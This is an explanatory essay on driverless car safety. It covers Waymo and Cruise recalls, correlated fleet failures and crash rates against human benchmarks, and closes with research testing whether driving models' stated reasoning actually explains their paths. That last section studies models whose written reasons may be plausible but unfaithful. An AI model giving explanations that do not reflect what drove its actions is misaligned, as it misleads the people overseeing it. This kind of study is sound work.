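
| Factor in the crash | Deaths in 2023 | Share of all road deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A driver over the 0.08% alcohol limit | 12,429 | 30% |
| Speeding | 11,775 | 29% |
| Distraction | 3,275 | 8% |
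| Drowsiness | 633 | 2% |

The rows overlap, because a drunk driver who was also speeding is counted in both. The figures are more reliable for alcohol than for distraction or tiredness, because a laboratory can measure the alcohol in a dead driver's blood, but no test shows that he was sleepy or looking at his phone. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity, estimated that 17.6% of fatal crashes between 2017 and 2021 involved a drowsy driver, roughly ten times the official share. NHTSA's own economists estimated that crashes involving distraction killed 10,546 people in 2019, more than three times the official count for that year.

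Death counts also leave out most crashes, since most kill nobody. An older NHTSA study gives a better idea of everyday mistakes. Its investigators examined 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007 and recorded the last failure before each one. Among failures by drivers, 41% were errors of recognition, such as not paying attention, and 33% were errors of decision, such as taking a bend too fast or misjudging a gap. Another 7% were mostly drivers falling asleep. The last failure may follow others, such as a badly designed junction, so the common claim that this study shows human error causes 94% of crashes overstates the result.

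Most of the triggers in the table are temporary states of the driver. Someone who runs off a bend at 2 a.m. after five drinks would probably drive it safely the next morning. A robotaxi doesn't drink or get tired, so its triggers are mostly in the scene around it, and it may fail in the same kind of place at any hour. The division isn't perfect, since low sun can blind a sober driver and dirt can cover a camera.

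### What driverless cars get wrong

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a recall report with NHTSA. For an ADS, a recall usually means a software update, and the cars may stay in service. These reports are the best public record of machine failures, but the companies write them and often give little detail about causes.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. It describes the defect as slowing without stopping for such water on faster roads, and it left the space for the cause blank. The system may have underestimated the risk from the water, or the planner may have given too much weight to the danger of stopping on a fast road. The research model Alpamayo-1.5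 similarly failed to brake in time for an obstacle it had detected.

Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles.

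Waymo says that in the May events the ADS wrongly gave priority to avoiding some other danger on the freeway "and/or" didn't recognise the construction zone. A system that hasn't recognised the zone treats the closed lane as an ordinary one, while a system that has recognised it may still enter if it ranks some other danger higher. For example, if a lorry ahead brakes suddenly, a planner that scores paths mainly by collision risk could favour the empty lane beyond the cones. A human driver would usually understand that the lane has no traffic because people are working in it.

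An older case involves Cruise, the former General Motors robotaxi company. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver beside a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The Cruise car moved right and braked hard but still hit her. After stopping, it tried to pull over and dragged her forward about 20 feet, according to California's Department of Motor Vehicles.

Cruise had designed its ADS to keep the car still after some collisions and pull it out of traffic after others, depending on features such as the point of impact and the apparent severity. Cruise told NHTSA that in this case the system wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and commanded the car to pull over. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that reviewed the crash for Cruise, found that the ADS neither classified nor tracked the woman after the impact, although her legs were still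 visible in one camera's view.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later the company paused its whole driverless fleet. It then recalled the software in 950 vehicles. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. NHTSA closed its investigation the following month. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) gives two reasons, the recall and the fact that Cruise had ceased business and had no systems left on public roads.

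### Noticing the mistake

People are bad at noticing that they have become unfit to drive. A drunk driver, for example, may feel fine. In a 2003 experiment on sleep loss, Hans Van Dongen and colleagues limited volunteers to six hours in bed a night for two weeks. The volunteers' attention kept getting worse, but after the first few days they reported feeling only slightly sleepier.

Human drivers usually notice their errors after making them. A driver who nods off and hits a rumble strip wakes up with a fright. A driver who turns into a closed lane by mistake and sees excavators around him realizes he shouldn't be there, so he slows down and looks for a way out.

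The Waymo cars in the closed lanes don't seem to have done this. Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in a Waymo in May when it entered a construction zone. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, he recalls construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and says the car sped up. Police chased it before it left the highway. This is one frightened passenger's account, but it fits Waymo's recall report, which describes cars driving "at speed" in construction zones.

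A network that fails to recognise a construction zone on the way in may well keep failing inside, because the car has no other way to detect the mistake unless engineers add one. Waymo's June update makes the car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, and improves its response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also made more remote assistance available for cars that have already entered. These changes give a car a chance to recover even if it should not have entered.

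The Cruise case needed a different check. The car's ADS had detected the collision but misclassified it, and it had no effective way of discovering the mistake, whereas a person who is unsure what he has hit can get out and look.

One clear advantage of machine drivers is that they keep detailed records. According to its report to NHTSA, Waymo found its first known school-bus violation through its own monitoring, without a police citation. When a human driver passes a school bus and nobody reports it, the driver may never learn of the mistake, and no engineer reviews the footage.

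### One flaw in 3,000 cars

Suppose a fleet has 3,000 cars, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing today. The expected number of failures is 3,000 × 0.001 = 3. That average stays the same whether the cars fail separately or together, but the spread around it changes enormously. The standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical day departs from the average, is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{N p (1-p)\,\big(1 + (N-1)\rho\big)}$$

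where $N$ is the number of cars and $p$ is each car's chance of failing. The correlation $\rho$ is 0 if one car's failure has no connection with another's, and 1 if all the cars always fail together.

If the cars fail independently, $\sigma$ is √(3,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 1.7. If a single trigger instead makes every car fail on one day in 1,000, and none fail on the other 999, $\sigma$ is 3,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999), or about 95.

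| | Independent failures | One common trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a day | 3 | 3 |
| Standard deviation | 1.7 | 95 |
| Days with no failures | 5% | 99.9% |
| Chance of a whole year with no failures | Practically zero | 69% |
| Failures on a one-in-1,000 day | About 10 | 3,000 |

A city can plan for about three stranded robotaxis a day, but not easily for 3,000 at once. A company with 70 remote agents on duty would then have about 43 stuck cars per agent. The common trigger also makes the fleet's past record a poor guide to its risk. The fleet would have a 69% chance of going a year without a failure, and during that year it would look much safer than a fleet with three small failures a day.

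Real fleets fall between these extremes, because a trigger in one place affects only the cars that pass it. But even a correlation of 0.01 would raise the standard deviation from 1.7 to 9.6. The seven cars that failed at the same cones on 18 May are a small real example. Waymo doesn't report how many of its other cars passed those cones correctly, so outsiders can't calculate each car's chance of failing there.

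A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 switched off traffic lights across a large area, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo later explained that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sent a request to remote staff to confirm this. One such request on an ordinary day would cause little trouble, but during the power cut so many cars sent requests at once that some had to wait for an answer.

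An error can also spread from one car to the next. In April 2024, a Waymo car in San Francisco pulled over in a coned-off area next to a Highway 101 on-ramp. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) reports that other vehicles followed it in, some driven by people and some by Waymo's software. The first car couldn't find another route because the only way forward was the freeway, which Waymo's cars were then using only with a human driver. Six Waymo cars got stuck, and staff took about half an hour to clear them. The company rerouted its other cars.

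The human drivers who followed the Waymo car show that people's errors aren't independent either. Ice can cause dozens of crashes in one morning, and many people drink on the same nights. Josef Fritz and colleagues (2020) found that fatal crashes in the United States rise by about 6% in the week after the clocks go forward. But most drivers are sober even on New Year's Eve, and they don't all misread the same traffic cone.

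A flaw shared by a fleet can matter even if it is extremely rare for any one car. Cruise estimated that its collision software could contribute to another crash with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A person who drives 13,500 miles a year would take about 740 years to drive 10 million miles. If each of Cruise's 950 cars drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover 10 million miles in 105 days and 100 million in less than three years.

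### Repairing a fleet with an update

People correct their driving one at a time. A driver who has a near miss with a cyclist may check the mirror more carefully for years, but the driver behind doesn't learn from it. Laws and campaigns reach more people but take much longer. In 1982, crashes involving a driver over today's alcohol limit accounted for 48% of US road deaths. That share took about 15 years to fall to around 30% and has stayed close to that level since.

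A company can quickly send the same correction to every car it owns, but identifying the fault and developing a good repair can be slow. Between November and December 2024, Waymo updated all 1,212 affected vehicles to make them less likely to hit chains and gates across the road. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes these collisions to how the system detected the barriers or how it responded to them. NHTSA had asked about seven of the collisions, and Waymo reported nine more. The update reached the whole fleet in seven weeks, but the earliest collision on NHTSA's list dated from December 2022, about two years before. Waymo worked on the problem during that time and released some improvements before this update.

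| Fault | Earliest event in the recall report | Repair reached the whole fleet | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains and gates | 4 December 2022 | 26 December 2024 | Waymo reported that collisions had become much less likely |
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | More incidents, which NHTSA is examining |
| Freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | Eleven incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November |
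| Flooded faster roads | 20 April 2026 | Temporary limits the same day, with a final repair still in development in May | Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets |

The construction-zone repair wasn't enough. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* and CBS News. The next day in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. It briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then filed another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. For now, its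 remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

An update can also add a fault, which software engineers call a regression, to every car that receives it. This happens partly because the same neural network weights that help recognise cones also help recognise other things, so training a network on more construction zones may slightly change its response to a cyclist in an orange jacket. Different parts of an ADS also depend on one another, so improving one can disrupt another, as happened when Waymo's new method of predicting intentions led its cars to drive past school buses.

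Engineers guard against regressions by testing each new version on a large library of old situations and then releasing it to a few cars first. This works well for common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If a fault occurs on average $r$ times per mile, the chance that it won't appear in $n$ miles of driving is about $e^{-rn}$. Suppose an update introduces a fault that occurs once in 10 million miles, and the company first tries it on 150 cars, each driving 150 miles a day for a week. Those cars cover 157,500 miles, so there is a 98.4% chance that the fault won't appear. Once all 3,000 of the company's cars have the update, they cover 450,000 miles a day, and the fault will appear about once every 22 days.

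Simulation can improve these odds if engineers think to include the right situation. School buses are an obvious thing to test, yet the first violation that Waymo traced to its school-bus fault came only after the faulty software was in wide use. No public sign of the problem appeared during the staged release.

### Ordinary bugs

Engineers routinely fix bugs without a theory of how the program reasons, and that describes the Cruise collision of October 2023 fairly well. The software misclassified an impact, and its response was wrong for what had happened. Cruise's engineers changed the collision software and reported that the car would have stayed still with the new version. The company closed before anyone could confirm this over many driverless miles.

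The collisions with chains and gates also look like an ordinary defect that Waymo reduced over several releases. The school-bus fault began as a typical software regression. This explanation will look less complete if NHTSA finds that the later incidents have the same cause.

A single faulty instruction is a less convincing explanation for the failures on flooded roads. Waymo kept its cars away from places and weather with a high flood risk, a sensible precaution that didn't change how a car responds to deep water. A proper repair may just have needed more time. Engineers may also have had no single instruction to correct, because the car has to judge from limited evidence whether it can cross.

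The failures in construction zones fit the explanation worst. Waymo's June update addressed recognition, priorities and speed, yet its cars were entering closed lanes again by October. The company told reporters that this happens in unusual circumstances, so the new incidents may have a different cause from those in May. But a problem that returns in new forms suggests the system hasn't learned what a closure is in general. A person who knows what cones are for will also keep out of a lane blocked by barrels or a parked work truck.

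The objection that a failure is just an ordinary bug is a good reason not to treat every recall as evidence of a strange kind of thought, but an ordinary bug still differs in practice from a human error. Every car with the same software has the bug, and the car usually has no way of noticing it.

### Errors that people make too

Driving onto a flooded road is the machine failure that most resembles a human one. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, over half of flood-related drownings happen when someone drives into dangerous water. Drivers often slow down, look at the water and decide to go on, and from the outside, the Waymo car did the same. Muddy water hides its depth from both eyes and cameras. But the National Weather Service has spent more than 20 years trying to correct human drivers by urging them to turn around, while Waymo placed new limits on its entire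 fleet in one day.

People also drive into construction zones, as those who followed the Waymo car in 2024 did. About 900 people died in US work-zone crashes in 2023, and many of those crashes involved familiar errors such as speeding or failing to notice a queue. It would be surprising if seven sober, attentive drivers steered between cones into closed lanes in one region on one day. If the cones were badly placed, some human drivers may have made the same mistake that day, but Waymo doesn't mention any.

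The robotaxi's mistake in the Cruise collision does not closely resemble a human one. A driver who had just seen a woman land in front of the car would be very unlikely to mistake the bump for a side impact and pull over. Human drivers have, however, dragged victims without realising it, and the human driver who caused the first impact in this case left the scene, which is worse than anything the robotaxi did.

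On the same day as its recall over closed freeway lanes, Waymo also recalled cars for a fault that looks even less like a human mistake. The recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed a police officer directing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Something then briefly hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. A person would normally remember that the officer was still there and wait for another signal. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

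Sudden braking is a harder case because human drivers do it too. In August 2024, Cruise recalled 1,194 vehicles because they could brake unexpectedly when a car or cyclist came up close behind. It had found eight collisions that might be related. Cruise disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion and said its own analysis showed that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers. Even if that was right, the triggers were partly different. People following closely can often see why the car in front might brake, such as a changing traffic light or a child near the kerb. A Cruise car could also brake because it had wrongly predicted the path of the driver behind, who would see nothing ahead to explain it.

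## Comparing a driving system with a careful human driver

A robotaxi that brakes for no apparent reason or drives in among traffic cones may still be much safer than the people it replaces. If it crashes less often than they do, how it reasons might not seem to matter. A parent whose child walks to school could sensibly prefer a street of odd but safe robotaxis to one of ordinary drivers, some of them tired, drunk or looking at their phones. Crash figures for Waymo support much of this objection.

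### Waymo's crash record

The latest peer-reviewed evidence is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a paper by Waymo's researchers. It covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel through January 2025. Waymo's crash data came from reports that companies must file with NHTSA. The human benchmark came from police-reported crashes and state mileage figures for similar vehicles and roads in the places where Waymo operates. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than the human benchmark in all three categories examined: crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or death.

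The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at junctions. Waymo had 96% fewer of these crashes involving an injury (confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer involving an airbag deployment (76% to 98%). Waymo did not do significantly worse than the benchmark in any of the 11 crash types studied.

Waymo also publishes newer figures on its website, based on similar methods. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

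| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

These figures count every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever was at fault. The reduction varies a lot by crash type. Waymo had seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with the benchmark's prediction of 93, but 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with a prediction of 169.

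Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison is possible. People don't report all their crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32% are missing. Without this correction, which favors Waymo, the benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. A more important limit is that the benchmarks leave out freeways, where Waymo's cars repeatedly entered construction zones in 2026.

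The best independent check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's rate of these crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

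The overall rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though Waymo had driven relatively little there. IIHS researchers had to judge from each crash report whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in that measure may explain some of the variation.

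*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for the overall driving population, and injury claims were 92% lower. The reductions were still 86% and 90% compared with only recent cars that have modern driver assistance, which suggests that Waymo's use of newer cars explains little of the difference.

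This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers would on the same city streets, and a city deciding whether to allow the service should give it a lot of weight.

### Companies that don't publish their miles

The evidence for other operators is much weaker. Among crashes serious enough to report to the police, IIHS identified 50 involving Cruise, ten involving Zoox and ten involving other companies. It couldn't calculate crash rates, because US companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo volunteered its driverless miles. IIHS president David Harkey says current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

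Researchers can compare the mix of crashes without knowing the mileage, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every company that files reports with NHTSA. But if 10% of a company's crashes happen at junctions, against 25% of human drivers' crashes, the company could still have more junction crashes per mile. This would be the case if it crashed more than two and a half times as often per mile overall.

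Tesla claims 3.1 million driverless miles. At the benchmark rate for Waymo's cities, an average human driver would have about a 52% chance of driving that far without a serious-injury crash, so a clean record on serious injuries would show very little about Tesla's safety. The distance is long enough to compare minor-injury crashes, since the benchmark predicts about 12 of them. That comparison would require someone to check Tesla's reports, as IIHS checked Waymo's, but Tesla's redactions make this difficult.

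### Modelling an attentive driver

Beating the average driver is a low bar, as Streetsblog NYC complains in a headline, because the average includes people who shouldn't be driving at all. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, makes the related point that human performance varies with experience, impairment and conditions, so a single average can hide important differences.

Nobody has a crash database of drivers who were always careful, so Waymo's researchers built a model of an always careful driver, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that no such driver exists, because everybody looks away from the road at times.

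The hardest part is deciding how quickly this imaginary driver reacts. A fixed reaction time, such as 1.5 seconds for a surprised driver, works badly. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of experiments in which a car ahead braked. Average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the time gap between the two cars when the braking began explained 88% of the variation. It is also unclear when to start timing the reaction. A driver approaching a red light expects the car ahead to brake and may already be slowing down before its brake lights come on.

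The solution is to time the response from the first surprising evidence. People watch a video of a real conflict and mark two moments. $T_1$ is when the first surprising evidence appears, such as brake lights on a clear freeway. $T_2$ is when the evidence has become conclusive. For a car ahead, the researchers set this at the moment its image is growing by 0.05 radians per second. They then fit a straight line:

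$$\text{response time} = a + b\,(T_2 - T_1)$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ come from data on real drivers, and the response time includes moving the foot to the brake. This first version used 36 braking events from a US study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 people.

Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed, 20 metres apart, and the front car is 1.8 metres wide. If the front car brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared, its image reaches the threshold after about 1.2 seconds. If it brakes half as hard, this takes about 1.9 seconds. The modelled driver therefore responds sooner to the more urgent event, as real drivers do.

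Waymo can make the imaginary driver quicker or slower by changing $a$. It uses a quicker driver for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles. The simulation then runs braking alone, braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right, and keeps whichever turns out best, whereas a real driver would have to choose one without knowing the result.

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used the model to replay fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the original drivers with either Waymo's ADS or the attentive driver. In 16 cases, another road user's actions forced the replacement to make an emergency manoeuvre. The ADS avoided 12 of these collisions and the attentive driver avoided ten. The ADS removed 93% of the risk of serious injury, compared with 84% for the attentive driver.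 The difference of two collisions is small, and Waymo ran the tests on its own simulator, but even matching an attentive driver is a demanding standard.

People can do worse than a model even when they know they are being studied. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) describes a different model, which matched people's median reaction times to within about 0.2 seconds in two test scenarios. In one scenario, about 10% of the participants crashed without any noticeable reaction. The researchers suggest that these participants may have been distracted, and the model doesn't represent distraction.

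Scanlon and colleagues state another limitation of Waymo's attentive driver model. The model takes over only when the conflict starts, at the speed and position the ADS had already chosen. This is a sensible way to isolate emergency reactions. But a careful driver also tries to avoid emergencies by keeping a safe distance and slowing down where something blocks the view, and the comparison doesn't measure whether the modeled driver would do that better or worse than the ADS.

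### The Santa Monica collision

This limitation matters for a collision outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth and ran across the road between it and a large SUV in front.

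The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph on a dry road in clear weather. It braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the ADS detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo did not publish the calculation with its statement. If the calculation followed the company's published method, the modeled driver was also going 17 mph when the girl appeared.

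A slightly slower car might not have hit her at all. With steady braking at a rate $a$, a car that slows from speed $v$ to speed $u$ covers a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2 - u^2}{2a}$$

The Waymo car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, so $v^2 - u^2$ was 17² − 6² = 253. With the same braking over the same distance, it would have stopped completely ($u = 0$) if it had started at √253, or 15.9 mph, which is about 1 mph slower.

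This calculation assumes that both cars brake equally hard and steadily, and that the girl appears at the same distance from each. It also treats "under 6 mph" as exactly 6. If the real figure was lower, the car could have started slightly faster than 15.9 mph and still stopped. A slower car also travels less far before its brakes take effect, which leaves it a little more room to stop. The girl had nearly crossed the front of the car when it hit her, so she might also have got clear of a car that arrived a moment later.

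The same arithmetic can be applied to Waymo's imaginary driver, who slowed only from 17 to 14 mph. Since 17² − 14² is 93, that driver was braking for just 93/253, or 37%, of the distance over which the ADS braked. With hard braking of 7 metres per second squared, this means the driver began to brake about 0.3 seconds after the ADS did. Keeping that delay and changing the starting speed gives these impact speeds:

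| Speed when the girl appears | Waymo's ADS | Attentive person, braking 0.3 seconds later |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 11 mph |
| 11 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

The ADS's quicker response was an advantage. An attentive person driving at 15 mph would have hit the girl harder than the Waymo car did. To stop in time, the person would have needed to be driving below about 12 mph.

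It is hard to say whether a careful driver would have been going that slowly. The Waymo car was well below the 25 mph speed limit, and many human drivers would have been faster. A writer at The Autopian, a motoring site, thought a human would probably have hit the girl too. But a 15 mph school zone had ended only 40 feet before the point of impact, and according to the NHTSA summary that The Autopian quotes, there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A parent who does the school run knows that children are about to get out of the queuing cars.

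NHTSA is examining whether the Waymo car showed appropriate caution near the school, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. The answer depends partly on why the car was doing 17 mph, which Waymo's statement doesn't explain. The driving system may have held its speed down because of the school, in which case it would probably also be cautious on the next street with children getting out of cars. Or the car may have been accelerating after the turn, and might have been doing 25 mph if the girl had appeared a few seconds later.

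### What a driving test leaves untested

A practical driving test in Britain involves about 40 minutes on the road, or about 13 miles at an average of 20 mph. Based on the benchmark for Waymo's cities, an average driver has about a 1-in-20,000 chance of an injury crash over that distance, and a driver ten times as dangerous has about a 1-in-2,000 chance. Both will almost certainly finish the test without one, so the examiner learns almost nothing about the candidate's crash rate.

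A driving test works because the examiner can assume that candidates have many abilities it doesn't check. For example, the examiner can assume that a candidate who stops for a police officer's hand signal will remember the officer when a passing lorry briefly hides him. The test only has to check what people of driving age often lack, such as control of the car and knowledge of the rules. New drivers crash more than experienced ones, so the assumption is not perfect, but it is good enough to make a short test useful.

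A Waymo car obeyed an officer's signals but failed to stay stopped once he was hidden from view. It would have passed a test of obeying signals, but an examiner would have been wrong to presume from that that it would also stay stopped. Testers have to check a machine separately for abilities that always come together in a person, and it isn't obvious in advance which abilities those are.

Developers therefore run far more tests than any learner takes. They can't test everything, because roads, speeds, weather and road users can combine in too many ways. Kusano and colleagues explain that Waymo's collision-avoidance tests concentrate on scenarios that separate quicker versions of the attentive driver from slower ones, with less emphasis on scenarios that the attentive driver would easily pass.

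That is efficient for comparing emergency reactions, but it selects tests by what people find difficult. An attentive person would rarely drive into a chain across a road or between cones into a closed lane, but Waymo's cars have done both. Kusano and colleagues recognise this gap and say that Waymo uses other methods, including simulations built from recorded driving, to look for failures in situations a person would handle easily. The recalls show that these methods have also missed some of those failures.

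### "Careful and competent" in UK law

The United Kingdom has chosen a standard above the average driver. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and to make the roads safer overall. "Careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for whether a person is driving safely, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

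The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, contains the government's draft of the statement. The draft has ten principles, including obeying traffic law, behaving predictably and operating only within the conditions the vehicle was designed for. The third would require vehicles to "predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively". A developer couldn't satisfy that just by showing that its car brakes sooner than a person would once a child has appeared. The tenth would require any comparison with human drivers to use people who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, so performing better than the average driver would not be enough.

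The draft sets no numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions. The department argues that early British deployments will be too small to produce statistically meaningful results, and that collision figures become available only after the decision to authorise a vehicle. It focuses instead on behaviour that officials can test before that decision. The agencies that run driving tests and approve vehicles have already adapted driving examiners' framework to automated vehicles, initially for commercial pilots.

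The department reasons that if a vehicle behaves as careful and competent drivers do, then automated vehicles collectively will be equivalent to such drivers. We can usually infer a person's general ability safely from their observed behaviour, but making the same inference about a machine assumes that it reasons like a person, which the example of the police officer's signal gives us reason to doubt. The law includes some protection against this mistake. Developers can submit evidence from simulation, track tests and real roads, and the government must assess the fleet's performance every year after authorisation.

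The standard is not yet in operation. According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the consultation on the draft was due to close on 9 September 2026, with a final statement going before Parliament in 2027. Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary documents, reports that the government expects the full regulatory framework by late 2027.

### From an average to a new situation

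A good average record is a sound basis for predicting similar performance, including in scenes that are new only in some detail, because the earlier miles included such scenes too. It gives much less information about how the system will handle a particular rare situation. Suppose one kind of scene occurs once in 10 million miles, and the ADS injures somebody every time. That would add only 0.1 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's present rate of 0.67, which is 82% below the benchmark, could already include those crashes.

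Suppose instead that the fleet has never failed in that kind of scene. In 271 million miles it would have met the scene about 27 times. If $p$ is the chance of failure each time, the chance of 27 successes in a row is $(1-p)^{27}$, which is above 5% as long as $p$ is below about 10.5%. A perfect record would therefore be compatible with failing one time in ten. A scene that comes up once in 100 million miles would have come up about three times, and three successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%.

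Even this calculation requires somebody to decide which 27 scenes were alike. To a person, a child getting out of a car in a queue is much the same hazard whether the car is a red hatchback or a white van. If the ADS responds to some feature that differs between the two, its successes with hatchbacks are poor evidence of how it will handle vans.

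## Whether a system's stated reasons explain its driving

The simplest way to learn which features of a street a driving system responds to would be to ask it. Some VLA models produce reasoning text without being asked. This is text the model writes before or beside its planned path, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk."

A person who said this would mean that she was stopping because of the pedestrian and would have driven on if the crosswalk had been empty. The model's sentence may not mean the same, because the model learned to write such sentences from examples that may never have been anyone's reasons. Song and colleagues made their examples by giving the language model GPT-4.1 the camera images, a description of the scene and the path the human driver went on to take, then asking it to explain the logic of that path. Human experts checked about a tenth of the results,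 but the drivers themselves contributed no reasons. A model trained on this material learns to write what a sensible observer might say about a drive after seeing how it went.

The sentences could still guide the model's path once it has learned to write them. Whether they do is a matter for experiment.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it sounds sensible to someone who knows the scene and the manoeuvre, and faithful if it names what actually produced the action, whether or not it sounds plausible. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg drew this distinction for language models in 2020.

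Suppose a car slows down on the street with the half-hidden child and outputs "slow down for the child between the parked cars". This explanation is plausible, and everything in it may be true. But it is unfaithful if the car slowed only because its speed had already been falling, which is a case of causal confusion. A faithful explanation would then be "slow down because the speed has been falling for two seconds", even though that sounds absurd.

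A model's design doesn't settle whether its stated reasons explain its driving. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, for example, write one sentence of reasoning before a separate generator produces the car's path. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), this generator uses the reasoning text together with the camera images, the car's recent motion and the instruction. Training determines how much the text affects the path.

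One way to test whether a model's stated reasons explain its driving is to change the text, keep the images the same and see whether the path changes. Suppose the model writes "stop for the pedestrian" and plans a stop. If the path stays the same when researchers replace that sentence with "the road is clear", the original sentence wasn't what made the car stop.

Researchers can also remove the pedestrian from the images and have the model write a new sentence and plan a new path. If the original sentence was faithful, both should normally change. If only the sentence changes, something else was producing the path. If only the path changes, the sentence doesn't reflect what is in the scene. But a change in both doesn't prove that the sentence guided the path, because the images could have altered each of them separately. Nor does an unchanged path prove that the sentence was unfaithful, because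 the car might also have had a red light.

### Changing the text in four models

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), Manalu, Wazir and colleagues applied the first test to four models. AutoVLA generates its reasoning and then its path as one sequence. ORION answers a series of questions about the scene and condenses the result into a single internal token for its planner. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 have the same design, but Alpamayo-1.5 received additional reinforcement learning.

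The researchers edited each model's own text in five ways. Two edits removed the content, either by deleting the text or by replacing it with meaningless characters of the same length. The other three changed the decision. In one, a language model rewrote it, so that "nudge left" around a truck on the right became "nudge right" around a truck on the left. In another, a fixed template negated the decision. In the third, the researchers replaced it with a decision from another scene.

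A path might shift after any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. The researchers therefore also had a language model paraphrase each text, and they subtracted the response to the paraphrase:

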